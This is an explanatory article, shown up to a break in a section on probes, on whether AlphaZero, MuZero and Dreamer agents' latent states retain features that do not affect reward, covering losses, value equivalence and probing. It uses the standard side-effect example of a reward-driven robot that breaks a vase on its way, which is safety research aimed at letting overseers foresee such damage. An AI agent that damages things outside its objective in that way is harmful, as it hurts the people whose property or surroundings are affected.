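# What AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer agents represent about features that do not affect reward

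## What are AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer, and when is a feature irrelevant to reward?

AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer are programs that learn by reinforcement learning, which means they act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust to earn more of it. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero followed in 2019 and learned the same board games, plus 57 Atari video games, without being given the rules. Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, controls simulated robots and plays video games, mostly from screen pixels.

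AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer all contain neural networks that turn an observation, such as a board position or a video frame, into a long vector of numbers called the latent state. The agent's choices depend on this vector, and researchers have spent several years trying to work out what information it contains. Most of the information they looked for was useful to the agent in some way. It is harder to determine whether the latent state also contains information about things that don't affect reward. This matters for safety because an agent rewarded for one task can damage something unrelated to that task. If the latent state contains information about that thing anyway, the agent or a person supervising it might be able to foresee the damage.

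### Reward, return, policy and value

At each step, an agent receives a full or partial observation of its environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) distinguishes the environment's state from the agent's internal state, which the agent's network computes from what it observes. When the observation reveals the environment's whole state, the setting is a Markov decision process (MDP).

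The return is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Dreamer's 2023 version uses $\gamma = 0.997$, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 74% of its full value and one 1,000 steps away for about 5%. Board games need no discount because the only reward comes at the end.

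A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function gives the return to expect from a state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there, which He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi, s_0 = s\right].$$

A state's value depends on the policy being followed. A chess position, for example, has a different value for a grandmaster than for a beginner, so a feature of the position can affect one policy's return but not another's.

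### AlphaZero: a network plus the true rules

AlphaZero combines one neural network with an exact copy of the game's rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines the network as a function $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f(s)$. Given a position $s$, it outputs a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. In chess the input is a stack of 119 planes of 8×8 squares. For each of the last eight positions, twelve planes show where the pieces stand, with one plane for each type of piece on each side, and two more mark repeated positions. The other seven planes give the side to move, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities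 of illegal moves to zero.

That input comes to 7,616 numbers. Each of the network's inner layers has 256 planes of 64 squares, or 16,384 numbers, which is more than twice as many. If the network loses a detail of the position, lack of room is probably not the reason.

AlphaZero learns by playing itself, starting from random parameters. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on several thousand of Google's specialised chips. The network learns to predict each game's outcome and to imitate the moves selected by a search. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong, and calls it surprising that a single architecture could play three games well.

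The search is Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead selectively. The current position is the root of a tree, and each branch is a possible move. A simulation walks down from the root, and at every position $s$ on the way it takes the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of times earlier simulations took it; $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of visits. The search therefore tries moves with high $P$ early, then tries them less often if they lead to positions with low values. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds it, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting $v$ to update the averages along the path. In training, AlphaZero runs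 800 simulations per move and then picks a move with probability proportional to its visits. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

Every position in this tree is real. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) write in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that, during search, AlphaZero gets from the rules the position after each move, the moves available there, and whether the game is over. Every pawn's location therefore stays correct at any search depth, even if the network ignores pawns entirely. AlphaZero's latent state is only the network's activations as it evaluates one position, and it never has to predict the next position.

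### MuZero: a search through latent states

MuZero runs nearly the same search without the rules. In their place it has three connected networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

MuZero's encoder $h$ turns past observations into a first latent state $s^0$. The dynamics model $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction network $f$ computes a policy and a value from any latent state, as AlphaZero's network does from a position. For Atari, the encoder receives the last 32 colour frames (96×96 pixels) and the last 32 actions. For chess, it receives the last 100 positions, which MuZero needs to predict draws correctly.

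To evaluate "left, then up" in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero encodes the screen, applies the dynamics model $g$ once for each move, and reads off the predicted rewards and the value at the end. Applying the dynamics model repeatedly without a new observation is called unrolling. MuZero never produces an image of the screen after the two moves. It checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree, and deeper in the tree it relies on the network having learned not to suggest illegal ones. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

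Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero by unrolling its model for five steps and comparing the predicted rewards, values and policies with what happened and with the search results. They state that nothing requires the latent state to match the true state, or to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. The agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. The theory behind this is called value equivalence, and it treats a model as good enough if it gives the same value calculations as the true environment, even if it gets other things wrong.

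### Dreamer: a model with a decoder

Dreamer also learns its own model, but one that has to be able to show what it has encoded. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, build its latent state from two parts. One part, $h_t$, is a running memory, and the other, $z_t$, describes the present moment:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

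At each step the model first updates the memory $h_t$ from the previous latent state and action. The encoder $q$ then produces $z_t$ from the memory and the new observation $x_t$. A separate network $p$ learns to predict $z_t$ from the memory alone, so the model can continue without observations. Further networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder reconstructs the observation from $h_t$ and $z_t$, and the reconstruction loss penalises its errors. In one demonstration the model received five frames of a maze and all the subsequent actions, and predicted the next 45 frames as video.

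Dreamer's policy network, the actor, learns from trajectories that the model generates. Training starts from the latent state of some stored experience, unrolls the model with the actor choosing the actions, and adjusts the actor towards actions that led to high predicted returns. Work on Dreamer calls this imagination. In the 2023 version it reaches 16 steps ahead, and a value network, the critic, estimates what lies beyond. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the target for the return as

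$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $V(z_{t+1})$ the critic's estimate. With $\lambda$ near 0 the target trusts the critic after a single step. With $\lambda$ near 1 it leans on the rewards that the model predicts further along; the textbook's sample code uses 0.95.

When Dreamer acts in the environment, it samples each action directly from the actor without searching. It looks ahead only during training, although a person with access to its world model could unroll it to see the predicted consequences of an action.

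*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the latest agent in the Dreamer line. It replaces the recurrent model with a network that compresses video frames and a transformer that predicts them. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play.

### Four ways a feature can stand to reward

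A feature is anything about the environment that can take different values, such as the square a bishop stands on, the colour of a wall, or whether a door is open. A feature is relevant to reward if changing its value, while everything else stayed the same, would change the return. There are four cases, which studies of these agents do not always distinguish.

Some features determine reward directly. In Atari, the feature is the points scored by a move. In chess, the only such feature for AlphaZero is the result of the game, so even winning the opponent's queen earns no reward in itself.

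That puts nearly everything a chess player cares about in a different class, instrumentally relevant features, which earn no reward but help to predict or obtain it later. King safety is a good example. Conventional chess engines such as Stockfish have a hand-written evaluation term for it. AlphaZero has no such term, and it learned whatever it represents about king safety because players with exposed kings tend to lose. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that early in training the network's value estimates mainly followed material, the pieces each side has left, and that king safety and mobility became important predictors of those estimates only relatively late. This kind of result shows that a network can learn a feature that earns no reward, but it isn't evidence about features that are also useless for predicting or obtaining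 reward.

Whether a feature is irrelevant can also depend on the policy. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with its goal at the left end and, at the right end, a pit that may be open or covered. The best policy walks left from every square, so the pit is irrelevant to its return. A policy that sometimes wanders right loses reward if the pit is open, which makes the pit relevant. Jong and Stone proposed ignoring a feature on the ground of "policy irrelevance", meaning that the agent can act optimally without it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes five rules for when a simplified model may treat two states as one. The loosest requires only that the same action be best in both, so states that differ only in whether the pit is open can merge. A stricter rule requires every action to have the same value in both, assuming optimal play afterwards. Under that rule, the model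 has to keep track of whether the pit is open, because stepping into the pit loses reward only when it is open.

Last come the features that are irrelevant under every policy, the reward-irrelevant features proper. Split the state into the feature $x$ and everything else, $y$. Then $x$ is reward-irrelevant if, for any two values $x$ and $x'$ and any sequence of actions,

$$\Pr(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots \mid x, y, a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots) = \Pr(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots \mid x', y, a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots).$$

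The definition uses sequences of actions because a badly trained policy might play worse in front of a red wall than a blue one. The wall's color would then affect that agent's return, but only because the agent reacts to it.

A random video playing behind a simulated robot meets the condition if it hides nothing and carries no information about the task. The board game Hex has a neater example. Two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. *The Combinatorial Game Theory of Rex+* (2026) defines a dead cell as one where, however the players fill the rest of the board, the outcome is the same whether that cell is empty, black or white. *The combinatorial game theory of Reverse Hex* (2026) shows a dead cell that cannot reach the black edge at the top. The white stones around it are already connected to one another, so a stone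 of either colour there adds nothing. Once the cell is filled, the colour of its stone is reward-irrelevant in the full sense.

Whether a cell is dead does matter to play, because putting a stone there wastes a move. In Reverse Hex, where both sides try to avoid connecting, doing so amounts to passing the turn, which can help the player. So a strong player has good reason to recognise dead cells but no reason to remember what colour they are. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked for dead cells among other concepts in a Hex-playing AlphaZero and tested whether it avoided filling them. They were therefore studying an instrumentally relevant feature, although the colour of the same cells is irrelevant.

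### Side effects

A side effect is a change that an agent causes in its environment but that does not affect its reward. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016): a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and no one can list everything in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the same point in terms of the objective, which covers only the box and so has the same value whether or not the robot knocks over the vase.

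Which of the four cases the vase belongs to depends on what happens after it breaks. If the pieces lie in the robot's path and slow it down, the vase is instrumentally relevant, and an agent that learns well has some reason to keep track of it. If they lie out of the way, every sequence of actions brings the same reward whether the vase is broken or whole, so the vase belongs to the same case as the colour of a stone in a dead cell. Even the strictest of the five merging rules, which preserves rewards and transitions one step at a time, then lets a model treat the room with the broken vase and the room with the whole one as the same, so a model could leave out the vase and still be perfect for planning.

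*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, requires that the patterns the agent might disturb be truly neutral to its reward, since an agent that is penalised for disturbing them learns nothing about avoiding side effects in general. It also acknowledges that side effects are hard to define. They have to be measured against a baseline, commonly the state the environment would have reached had the agent done nothing. *Concrete Problems* points out that penalising every change fails because the agent would then resist changes that happen naturally or through other people. The definition based on inaction also counts harmless changes, such as footprints in dust, as side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) calls a side effect "negative" only if it changes a feature that the user does not expect or want to change.

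Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the reward function. If tomorrow's task is to put flowers in the vase, breaking it today will reduce tomorrow's reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) therefore gives the agent an extra reward for staying able to carry out other tasks later, which makes the vase relevant to reward. AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer in their ordinary form do not have this extra reward.

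A vase also differs from a background video in that the agent can affect it. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides the latent state of a Dreamer 4-style model by whether the agent controls a feature and whether the feature is relevant to reward. Its example of an irrelevant feature is a changed background. A vase would be controllable but irrelevant, which is the group to check for side effects. The paper's notion of relevance is narrower than the one above, because the groups that count as relevant learn to predict the reward of the current step. A feature such as king safety, which affects reward many moves later, could therefore be classed as irrelevant.

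Whether an agent's latent state holds a reward-irrelevant feature and whether the agent or an overseer could use that feature to foresee a side effect are separate questions. Researchers test the first with probes, small models that learn to predict the feature from the latent state. The second depends a good deal on the agent's design. AlphaZero simulates moves with the game's rules, which carry every detail of the board forward, so anyone can check what a line of play will disturb by inspecting the simulated positions, without examining the network. MuZero looks ahead through latent states alone, so whatever its encoder drops is missing from every future it predicts. Dreamer's decoder can turn predicted latent states into pictures that a person can check, but the predictions themselves might be wrong. The vase might be present in the first latent state and gone after ten predicted steps,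 or the model might show it whole after an action that would have smashed it.

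## What does training oblige each agent's latent state to keep?

Training changes a network's parameters to reduce its loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. The latent state has to contain the information the network needs to reduce that loss. It may also contain other information, but the loss can be equally low without it.

A small example helps compare the three agents. A robot has to carry a parcel to a doorway. It can cross a square where a vase stands, which takes two moves and breaks the vase, or go round by two other squares, which takes three moves. Delivery earns a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the broken pieces don't slow the robot down. Whether the vase is intact or broken is therefore reward-irrelevant in the full sense. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route has a return of 0.9 and the detour 0.81, so a robot that plans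 well will break the vase.

### AlphaZero's loss

Silver and colleagues train AlphaZero's network to minimise

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The value term compares the game's actual result $z$ with the predicted result $v$. The policy term compares the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities from the tree search. The last term is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared parameters $\theta$, pulling each towards zero.

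Suppose an AlphaZero-style agent controls the robot, with an exact simulator of the room in place of the rules of chess. The vase has no effect on $z$, so a network that ignores it can predict the return as well as one that doesn't. Ignoring the vase usually doesn't increase the policy loss either, but it can, because the search starts from the network's own probabilities and values. If a freshly initialised network happens to favour one of two equally good moves whenever the vase is intact, the search may favour it too, and the policy term then trains the network to reproduce that preference. Nothing corrects the preference unless another move is clearly better, so the policy loss can depend on the vase even though the return doesn't.

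### MuZero's loss

MuZero's loss has the same ingredients plus a reward term, and adds them up over several predicted steps. In simplified notation, the loss that Schrittwieser and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MuZero}} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\, \ell^{\text{reward}}_k + \ell^{\text{value}}_k + \ell^{\text{policy}}_k \,\Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $k$ counts the steps unrolled along the actions the agent actually took. The reward term is dropped for board games because they give no reward until the end.

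The value target reflects outcomes beyond the five unrolled steps. In board games it is the final result, and in Atari it combines the rewards of the next ten steps with the search's estimate of what comes after them. An instrumentally relevant feature can therefore affect the loss even if it influences reward only long after the unrolling stops.

MuZero's latent state has to hold more than AlphaZero's because no simulator supplies the next position. If a key in the robot's hand will matter four moves from now, the first latent state must contain the key in some form, or the prediction at step four will be wrong. The vase, however, changes no rewards or returns, and it can affect the policy term only through the same sort of accidental habit as in AlphaZero.

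### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what such a model may get wrong. They start from the Bellman operator, the standard one-step calculation of value. It takes a policy $\pi$, a model made up of rewards $r$ and transition probabilities $p$, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state:

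$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; s'\sim p}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big].$$

The result is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted number attached to the state that follows. Repeating the calculation, from any starting function, converges on the true value function of $\pi$. Choose some policies, $\Pi$, and some functions, $\mathcal{V}$, to test with. Two models are value equivalent on that choice if

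$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V},$$

where the tilde marks the operator of the learned model.

Nearly everything depends on which functions $\mathcal{V}$ contains. Suppose it contains all of them, and $\Pi$ contains all policies. Take the function that is zero everywhere: the operator returns the reward alone, so the two models must agree on rewards. Now take a function that is 1 in a single state $s^*$ and 0 elsewhere, with a policy that always chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The operator returns

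$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, p(s^* \mid s,a),$$

so the models must also agree on the probability of reaching $s^*$. Going through every state and action in this way settles all the transition probabilities, and only the true model passes.

In the parcel room, for example, let the test function be 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. For the direct route, starting with the vase intact, the true room gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A model in which the vase survives gives 0, so its error is obvious.

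A model tested only against the value functions of the delivery task can merge "intact" and "broken" into a single state and still have zero value error. The doorway is one move from the vase square, so the value there is 1 whether the vase is intact or broken. Entering that square from the start therefore gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The merged model also gives 0.9, and it gives the correct 0.81 for the detour. The value error is also zero for a model in which the vase never breaks, or breaks when the robot walks round it, or mends itself every other step.

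One can count how much freedom this leaves. The room has five squares and two conditions of the vase, which makes ten states, and if the robot has two actions there are twenty pairs of state and action. For each pair, a model has to give some probability that the vase is broken afterwards. The delivery task constrains none of these twenty numbers. More generally, Grimm and colleagues show that when rewards are known, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a space of possible transition models with dimension at most

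$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big),$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The bound reaches zero when there are as many independent policies as actions and as many independent functions as states. Here that would take ten functions. Value functions that depend only on the robot's square can supply at most five.

### Proper value equivalence, and policies that notice the vase

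Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, loosen the requirement further. Instead of comparing one application of the Bellman operator they compare $k$ of them. Each application shrinks the influence of the starting function by a factor of $\gamma$, so as $k$ grows the choice of function stops mattering, and what remains is the set of models

$$\mathcal{M}^{\infty}(\Pi) = \{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi\}.$$

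A model in this set is properly value equivalent, meaning it gives every policy in $\Pi$ its true value. One of the paper's propositions covers what it calls superfluous features. If the state consists of $x$ and $y$, and $v_\pi(x,y) = v_\pi(x)$ for every policy in $\Pi$, then the set contains models that would fail one-step tests against all functions, because a model may give $y$ "arbitrary dynamics" without harming the plan.

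The vase does not fully fit this condition, because a policy's actions can depend on it. A robot that turns back whenever it sees broken pieces has a return that depends on the vase, like the agent that plays worse in front of a red wall. A model that gets the vase wrong will predict that robot's return incorrectly. The merged model's error is still zero for any fixed sequence of actions and for any policy that ignores the vase, including the optimal one.

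Proper value equivalence also allows errors about things that matter to reward. Grimm and colleagues sampled a properly value-equivalent model of a four-room grid world and followed the environment's optimal policy inside it. The paths contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid forbids, but the errors balanced out, so the model still gave every policy the right value. Someone who tried to read the robot's future route from such a model would be misled, even though the route is far more relevant to reward than a vase.

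How close does MuZero come to this ideal? *Proper Value Equivalence* analyses a simplified MuZero, with squared errors throughout and no policy term. Under a smoothness assumption about the value errors,

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\ell^{\text{MuZero}}\big] \;\ge\; \big(\text{proper value-equivalence error for } \pi\big)^2$$

for some constant $C$, where $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data. Driving the loss to zero therefore makes the model value equivalent for that one policy. The guarantee that planning in the model finds an optimal policy needs the values to be right for all deterministic policies, which is a great deal more. He and colleagues later found that trained MuZero models do lose accuracy on policies unlike the ones that gathered their data.

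### A wider range of goals

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding tests can shrink but never enlarge the set of models that pass. Suppose the robot must also be able to put flowers in the vase. The value of that task is high if the vase is intact and zero if it is broken, so adding the task's value function to $\mathcal{V}$ fixes all twenty probabilities that the delivery task left open, and the merged model now fails.

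*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion by looking at what an agent can do instead of how it learned. It proves that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which can be extracted from the agent's policy. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. The argument depends on the breadth of goals. An agent that can reliably achieve goals about the vase must have learned how its actions affect the vase, but an agent trained only to deliver parcels needn't have, however well it delivers them.

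### When predicting reward does recover the whole state

There are settings in which a MuZero-style learner has to recover everything. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, study systems whose state $x_t$ changes linearly, with some random noise:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t, \qquad \text{cost}_t = x_t^{\top} Q x_t + u_t^{\top} R u_t.$$

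The learner observes $y_t$, chooses the control $u_t$ and incurs a cost, which acts as negative reward. It fits a function of its recent history to the total cost over the next $d$ steps, where $d$ is the dimension of the state. It then predicts later costs to learn how its latent state changes, and never tries to reconstruct $y_t$.

Tian and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the latent state comes close to the best available estimate of the full state, up to a change of coordinates, and that the resulting controller's excess cost shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. They also show that in the MuZero-style version, the encoder and a one-step dynamics model can end up using different coordinates, because rotating the latent state leaves the predicted costs unchanged. The algorithm needs an extra step to align them, whereas MuZero avoids the problem by predicting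 several steps ahead.

The result depends on an assumption about what shows up in the cost:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{d-1} (A^t)^{\top} Q A^t \succeq \mu^2 I, \qquad \mu > 0.$$

In words, every direction in which the state can vary must affect the cost within $d$ steps, even if it costs nothing at first. Take two coordinates, and let only the first, the parcel's distance from its target, enter the cost. If the second is a drift that pushes the parcel along, then for instance

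$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.81 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has full rank, so the condition holds and the learner recovers the drift, an instrumentally relevant feature. Now let the second coordinate be how far someone has pushed the vase from its usual place, and replace the 0.5 with 0 because the parcel doesn't care. Then

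$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.81 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the assumption fails. The algorithm chooses the size of its latent state by counting the directions that help to predict cost. Here it would count one, and the vase would be gone. The theorem is good evidence that reward alone can teach an agent about unrewarded things that matter later. It excludes reward-irrelevant features by assumption.

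### Dreamer's loss

Dreamer is the one agent of the three whose loss mentions the vase directly, as long as the vase is in view. Hafner and colleagues train the world model on a weighted sum of three losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big],$$

where

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t,h_t),$$

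$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t,x_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t,x_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big).$$

The three parts of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ cover the observation $x_t$, the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues, $c_t$. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution over $z_t$ departs from what the model predicted from memory alone, so it penalizes information the model did not predict. The symbol sg means that the part it encloses is held fixed, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the predictor to match the encoder, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, at a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to be more predictable. Neither loss has any effect on training while the divergence is below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits.

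Information about the vase can't help predict reward or continuation. The reconstruction loss favors keeping it in the latent state, while the KL terms may penalize keeping it. Each detail missing from the reconstruction raises the loss, but a small one raises it only slightly. *MuDreamer (2024)* describes pixel reconstruction as forcing all information about the observations through the model's hidden state, which would be true if the reconstruction were perfect.

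Suppose the vase covers 3×3 pixels of a 64×64 image, the size that Dreamer receives in Minecraft. That is 9 pixels out of 4,096, or 0.22%. As a rough calculation, take the reconstruction loss to be half the squared error, summed over all pixels and their three colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the intact and broken vase differ by $d$ in each of the 27 values, and let both conditions be equally common. A model that doesn't know which it is does best by painting the average, which is wrong by $d/2$ everywhere. Knowing the answer therefore saves

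$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 27 \times (d/2)^2 \approx 3.4\,d^2$$

per frame. For $d = 0.5$ that comes to 0.84.

The penalty for encoding the vase's condition is smaller than the saving in reconstruction. Distinguishing between two equally likely conditions takes $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, which at a weight of 0.1 adds about 0.07 to the encoder's loss, or nothing if the total for the scene stays below the 1-nat threshold. The penalty also applies mostly once, because the model can predict the vase's condition in later frames after it has entered the memory $h_t$, while the saving in reconstruction recurs in every frame that shows the vase. On these figures, a vase in plain view is well worth encoding.

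By the same sum, Dreamer's loss discourages encoding unpredictable details, and their relevance to reward has little effect. Television static behind the robot is as irrelevant as the vase, but it changes unpredictably, so the KL terms penalize encoding it again at every step.

Several things could still keep the vase out of the latent state. If it is broken in only one frame in a hundred, the model can always predict a nearly whole vase with little average error, and encoding the vase's actual condition saves only about a twenty-fifth of the figure above. This is a problem for anyone interested in side effects, since rare damage is what they would most like the model to represent. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reconstruction gradient grows with pixel area, whatever role those pixels play in the dynamics. A moving background that fills 90% of the frame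 has about 400 times as many pixels as the vase and competes with it for the same latent state. Once the vase is out of view, the loss favors remembering it only if it comes back into view within the same 64-step training sequence.

An experiment by Hafner and colleagues suggests that reconstruction is what shapes Dreamer's latent state. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the gradients from reward and value prediction or the gradients from reconstruction from influencing the representation. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction signal. However, the experiment measured scores, so it doesn't show whether the latent state kept any particular irrelevant detail.

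### Why "not obliged to keep" doesn't mean "discarded"

AlphaZero and MuZero may still encode the vase in their latent states, even though their losses neither reward nor penalize doing so. A network that learns by small adjustments doesn't delete information just because the information is unused. To make the value prediction insensitive to the vase, the last layers only have to ignore the part of the latent state that encodes it.

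The design of the networks gives several reasons to expect leftovers. Training starts from random parameters, and a random linear map with at least as many outputs as inputs almost never sends two different inputs to the same output. Some details can get lost in the nonlinear steps that follow, but an untrained network already passes on a good deal of what it receives. AlphaZero and MuZero then use residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its own input:

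$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + F(x_{\text{in}}).$$

Much of a feature can be copied from block to block unless $F$ learns to cancel it. MuZero's encoder has 16 such blocks. The latent state is also often large enough to hold the feature. For chess, MuZero's latent state consists of 256 planes of 64 squares, the same size as AlphaZero's inner layers.

A latent state can also carry information about a feature that does not affect reward through that feature's correlation with something else the state records. In the parcel room, the vase is broken if the robot has crossed the vase's square. A latent state that records the robot's recent path therefore indicates whether the vase is broken, even if the network encodes nothing about the vase itself. This indirect record would be unreliable if something else, such as a cat, could break the vase.

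Other parts of the design tend to remove information about the vase. Weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each update, and nothing counteracts this for a parameter that serves only to represent the vase. If the shrinkage were one part in 100,000 per update, such a parameter would fall to less than a thousandth of its starting size over the 700,000 updates of AlphaZero's training. Parameters that also represent useful features would survive, and might continue to represent the vase too. Dreamer's 2023 version uses no weight decay, so its KL terms have to remove the information instead.

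Bottlenecks also limit what the latent state keeps, but less selectively. In Atari, MuZero's encoder reduces 32 frames of 96×96 pixels to 256 planes of 6×6, or 9,216 numbers, whereas a single colour frame has 27,648. Each cell of the 6×6 grid stands for a patch of 16×16 pixels, and a 3×3-pixel vase would fill 3.5% of that patch. The vase could fit in the cell's 256 numbers, but it has to share them with everything else in the patch over 32 frames. An irrelevant detail is therefore more likely to survive in MuZero's chess network than in its Atari network, although the two losses are almost the same.

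Information about the vase in the first latent state is also of limited use, because the loss doesn't train MuZero's dynamics model to update it when the robot walks through the vase. The dynamics model is built from residual blocks too, so it may copy "intact" from one predicted step to the next.

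## How can a probe show that a feature is present?

The losses of AlphaZero and MuZero don't determine whether the latent state contains the vase's condition, and Dreamer's only makes it likely, so researchers have to check. The numbers in the latent state are hard to interpret directly because a network can spread one feature over hundreds of them, so researchers train a probe to predict the feature from those numbers. If the probe predicts well on new data, the latent state contains information about the feature. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

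### A probing experiment, step by step

Suppose a Dreamer-style agent has learned to deliver parcels. An experimenter first records episodes along with the vase's true condition at every step, which a simulator can supply. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, recorded episodes and true states in this way for three kinds of agent, including DreamerV3 (the 2023 version), on simple simulated machines such as a pole balanced on a cart. They recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each machine, using random actions to cover many different situations.

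A skilled agent can be a poor source of recordings. The parcel robot always breaks the vase on its way, so a probe could use the robot's position alone to predict perfectly whether the vase is broken. To prevent this, the experimenter can break the vase before a randomly chosen half of the episodes and keep only the frames from before the robot reaches it.

Next the experimenter freezes the agent, so that its parameters stay fixed, runs the recordings through it and saves the latent state $z$ at every step. The simplest probe for a yes-or-no feature is linear. It multiplies each number in $z$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

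$$\hat p(\text{broken} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top} z + b)}}.$$

Training a linear probe adjusts only the weights $w$ and the bias $b$. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed DreamerV3 agents whose latent states have 1,536 numbers, so a linear probe has 1,537 parameters. They also used a small neural network as a probe, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. It has about 205,000 parameters and can find features that a linear probe cannot.

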